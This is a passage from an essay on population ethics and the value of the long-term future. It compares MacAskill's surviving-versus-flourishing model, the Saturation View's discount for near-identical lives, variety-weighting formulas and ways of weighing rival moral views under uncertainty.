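### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates *surviving*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value, from *flourishing*, how good the future is if we avoid one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the two to estimate the future's expected value.

In his illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future has 10% of the best feasible value, so the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

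The ratio of 36 to 1 comes almost entirely from the assumption that surviving futures have 10% of the best feasible value. If they had 80%, as they might on a bounded view, removing the risk and perfecting the future would each gain 16 points. The illustration also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is doubt about how much anyone can improve flourishing, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

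*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive number. The paper also argues that MacAskill understates his own case. With hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the best feasible value, which would make improving it astronomically important. But it would also be very hard to improve substantially, because if each factor averages a half, perfecting one only doubles that 10⁻²⁰.

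MacAskill also takes a side in the argument about the prime-finder, because he counts a takeover by misaligned AI among the catastrophes that leave roughly no value. Tyler would disagree. Suppose every failure to survive led to a machine civilisation worth 5% of the best feasible future. Preventing failure would then gain 1 point instead of 2. If the machine civilisation were worth −10%, preventing failure would gain 4 points.

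### Copies and variety

In the research station example, much depended on whether a design was counted once or every time it appeared, and the same question arises for lives. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a forum post, rates ten people who are all different as more valuable than ten equally happy people who are exactly alike. Its author also finds it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one.

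A simple formula can express this. Let each kind of life contribute the square root of its number:

V = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + …

A trillion copies of one kind score √10¹², or 10⁶. A trillion lives split evenly among a million kinds score 10⁶ × √10⁶, or 10⁹, a thousand times as much. Every extra copy adds something on this formula, but the trillionth adds only one two-millionth as much as the original.

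The formula probably gives variety too much weight. If we also multiply each kind's contribution by how good its lives are, the varied trillion rank higher even when their lives are only a five-hundredth as good as the copied ones. Many people would give up a little welfare for variety, but few would give up that much.

The score also depends heavily on the sameness rule, which decides when two things count as one kind. N lives score √N if they are all of one kind and N if each is its own kind. The prime-finder's 10¹¹ stations score about 316,000 if they all count as one kind, and 100 billion if testing a different number makes each station its own kind.

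### Discounting near-identical lives

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gives a more careful theory. It starts from a problem with standard views. In one imagined world, Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. In another, Homogeneity, the same number of people are all copies of the happiest person in Variety. Most people would probably prefer Variety.

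But two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. The first is that raising some people's welfare without lowering anyone's makes a world better. By that principle, Variety would improve if everyone in it became as happy as its happiest person. The second is that worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good, which makes the improved Variety as good as Homogeneity. So Homogeneity must be better than the original Variety. Anyone who disagrees has to restrict at least one of the principles.

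MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a map on which similar kinds are close together. A good experience lights up its own place on the map and the area nearby. More welfare in the same area makes it brighter, but by less and less, up to a limit. Bad experiences have their own light, which counts against the total. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

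Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the amounts of positive and negative welfare at or near the kind s, and φ is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. C(s) is the most value available at s, and μ measures the size of each part of the map.

His toy version is a grid of nine cells, with barely pleasant experiences in the centre and eight better kinds around it. Each better kind spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the cells that touch it. A cell with x units of welfare then scores φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and the world's score is the sum over all nine cells. If a world's 60 units of welfare all belong to one kind in the middle of a side, they spread over six cells at 10 units each, and the world scores 6 × 10/11, or about 5.5. If the eight better kinds share the 60 units equally, the world scores about 7.7. Adding welfare to the first kind alone can never raise the score above 6, because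 it reaches only six cells and each scores less than 1.

In a reply to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a second blissful clone adds almost as much value as the first, and that the theory's discount for copies matters only when there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates. Changing the colour of a background object doesn't avoid the discount, because the altered experience is still nearly the same as the original.

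On this theory, variety counts only among things that have welfare. An unconscious prime-finder scores zero, however varied its machinery and mathematics. If a prime-finder's workers are happy but much alike, 10¹⁷ of them might fill one small region and add little value beyond it. But a modest number of happy prime-finders could be worth having because they are strange. MacAskill thinks a future with many kinds of humanlike life, but no alien or artificial kinds, could miss most of the possible value.

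The ceiling also helps with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the unwelcome result that, if we add up welfare, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a world of excellent lives, however many it contains. The Saturation View avoids this by assuming that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the map. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose this assumption partly because it gives the result he wants. *Eigenism* (2026) reaches a similar limit by dividing the credit for shared information among everyone who has it. If M barely happy newcomers join N flourishing people, the newcomers' contribution grows with M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1.

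A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling. A logarithm also gives diminishing returns, but it never stops rising, so a future with enough barely happy lives would again rank higher, though it would need far more of them. The preference for Variety over Homogeneity doesn't show that value has a ceiling, since a logarithm can capture that preference too.

### Does unseen variety benefit anyone?

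The strongest-sounding objection to the Saturation View resembles the objection about Moore's unseen sunset. *The Reified Referent* describes two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the second, one eats the meal and the other gets a foot massage that feels exactly as good. The Saturation View gives the second world a higher value, although nobody in it is better off. According to the essay, this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

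MacAskill accepts that variety need not benefit anyone to be valuable, because his claim is about the pattern of value in the world. He points out that people would want variety within one very long life, even if they could remove boredom, and that utilitarians already give little weight to the boundaries between persons. The argument appeals mainly to people who share that attitude, since someone who thinks the boundaries matter can want a varied life for themselves without wanting strangers to differ from one another.

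A better reply is that many familiar judgements also concern patterns that nobody feels. If two people live in separate sealed rooms, one with welfare of 2 and the other with 10, many people would prefer that each had 6, though neither occupant would notice the inequality. Nobody feels the total that utilitarians add up, either. The essay raises both points and calls the one about totals puzzling, but answers that a sum at least counts only things that somebody feels.

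A reader of MacAskill's reply suggested that welfare itself might require variety. If friendship is good for people and a friendship with one's own clone is worth less, the happiest world can't consist of copies of one person. It could still consist of copies of one community or of one improved Earth. The reader didn't find such a world obviously worse than a more varied one, and many people who dislike the idea of a world of clones might agree.

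MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his theory concerns very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then adding more of one kind of suffering to a world that already contains a vast amount of it hardly makes that world worse. One new, mildly pleasant life could then make up for adding a huge number of tortured lives. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny risk of enough suffering would outweigh any utopia.

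Distant events are also a problem, because the value of a new life depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere. Discovering a galaxy of happy prime-finders would lower the value of creating more here. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of life may already contribute as much value as it can, so nothing anyone does would change the total. The draft acknowledges that this may be the actual world, and suggests using infinitely small differences to break the tie.

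Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the map itself. It argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people learn in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody can write this knowledge down in advance. This is a good reason not to let a planner fill in the map, but a weaker reason to think that Homogeneity would be just as good as Variety if both somehow came about.

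### *A Formula for Fun*

*A Formula for Fun* (2026) tries to put nearly everything into one score. It began as a joke, and its author still calls it one "to a large extent". "Fun" here means truly good experience, and the post imagines it as a field that is strong wherever a mind is flourishing and zero in empty space. One could add up the whole field, count the different kinds of fun, or measure how fast fun is growing. The formula combines these:

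- It adds up all the fun but discounts experiences that repeat earlier ones.
- It gives extra weight to the worst-off beings and to the greatest heights.
- It rewards a civilisation for becoming capable of new kinds of fun.
- It penalises lives of sustained decline and puts a price on using up energy.

The author then tried to break the result and found that an adversary could do so by changing only the sameness rule. If the rule is too coarse, novelty soon runs out, and the best future is a small museum with one example of each masterpiece the rule counts as distinct, while the rest of space stays empty. If the rule is too fine, nothing counts as a repeat, so the discount disappears and the formula ranks huge numbers of barely happy near-duplicates highest.

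An inconsistent rule can reward a loop. For example, if it compared each song only with the previous one, three songs in rotation would always count as new. The rule might also exaggerate differences that are easy to produce. The prime-finder, for instance, can most easily vary the number it tests. Following a rule that counted every new number as a new kind of experience would mean filling the galaxy with prime tests, provided that something enjoyed them.

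The author proposes three repairs. The first is to compare each experience with the whole region of experiences that minds have already had, which stops the loop because a second round adds nothing new to that region. The second is to treat the choice of sameness rule as an uncertain moral question, so that the formula considers several rules at once. The third is to assign value to the development of a lasting mind. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read would then get full credit, while a mind created only to repeat somebody's first sunrise would get almost none.

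These repairs help, but the author admits that an adversary could still manufacture fake development in throwaway minds. Using several sameness rules raises another problem. In the square-root example, a trillion lives score 10⁶ if a rule treats them all as alike and 10¹² if it treats them all as different. An equal average is about 5 × 10¹¹, which is not a neutral compromise because almost all of it comes from the finer rule. The author would also give extra weight to whichever theory does worst, but this isn't neutral either because it gives the coarser rule more influence.

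A commenter disputed the post's claim that almost every idea of a good future amounts to some operation on a field of fun. The commenter argued that people who believe in duties, virtues, tradition or God would have to distort their views badly to fit, as would people who care about whole life stories or about people getting what they actually want. The commenter also said that even a happy person isn't a sum of happy atoms, and a galaxy-sized mind might not be a sum of its parts either. The objection limits how many views the formula can cover, but it has less force against the author's stated aim of describing one person's preferences.

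### When nobody knows which view is right

A person who is unsure whether experience, complexity or variety matters could score futures under each view and average the scores, weighted by their confidence in each view. But the views don't share a unit, and the choice of how to convert their scores to a common scale can reverse the ranking.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that only felt welfare matters and 10% confident that complexity does, with every station counted. The prime-finder's workers feel nothing, so its galaxy scores 0 on the welfare view. If the small society scores 1 on both views, the galaxy averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10⁹, or 100 million. If the better of the two on each view scores 1 instead, the same beliefs give the society an average of about 0.9 and the galaxy 0.1.

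Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem among welfare views. They consider one view that sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one that limits both, and one that limits only how good it can be. Their example compares a cautious plan, which will probably bring about the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

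If we set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, the ambitious plan scores far below extinction, because the worst feasible future scores −10,000 on the view with an upper limit on value but no lower one. But if we instead give a unit of suffering or happiness the same value on every view where it seems to mean the same thing, the ambitious plan comes out ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that fixing the best feasible future at 1 has an odd consequence, even though it looks fair. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than people had thought, which made the best feasible future vastly better on an unlimited view. Someone using this method would have had to give that view less than a billionth of its earlier influence over ordinary choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour methods that give unlimited views more influence, though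 they don't insist on this. Such methods would make the prime-finder's size matter more, whether its workers' lives are good or bad.

People may also be unsure about goods that nobody has thought of yet. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, a futurist, suggests that value may have arrived in steps, first with life, then with feeling, then with creatures that care about justice. He sees no reason why this should stop with humans, who might be like a primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the highest good. If he is right, any formula written now probably leaves out something important. That doesn't mean the prime-finder would discover what is missing, since it would have no reason to look.

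In 2022, Soares estimated directly instead of using a formula. He sorted futures into seven grades and gave rough odds for several scenarios. The percentages below are his odds, converted and rounded, for the scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. They are one person's opinion, and he called his numbers unstable and off-the-cuff.

| Grade | Meaning | Soares's estimate |
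|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of experience | 7% |
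| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares puts a universe full of paperclips in Unconscious Meh, and an unconscious prime-finder would presumably belong there too. That grade covers everything from no better than empty space to just short of Pretty Good, so Soares and Tyler could agree on the grade and still disagree about whether the galaxy is worth having. Soares also allows that aliens that feel nothing could turn galaxies into something he would call cool.
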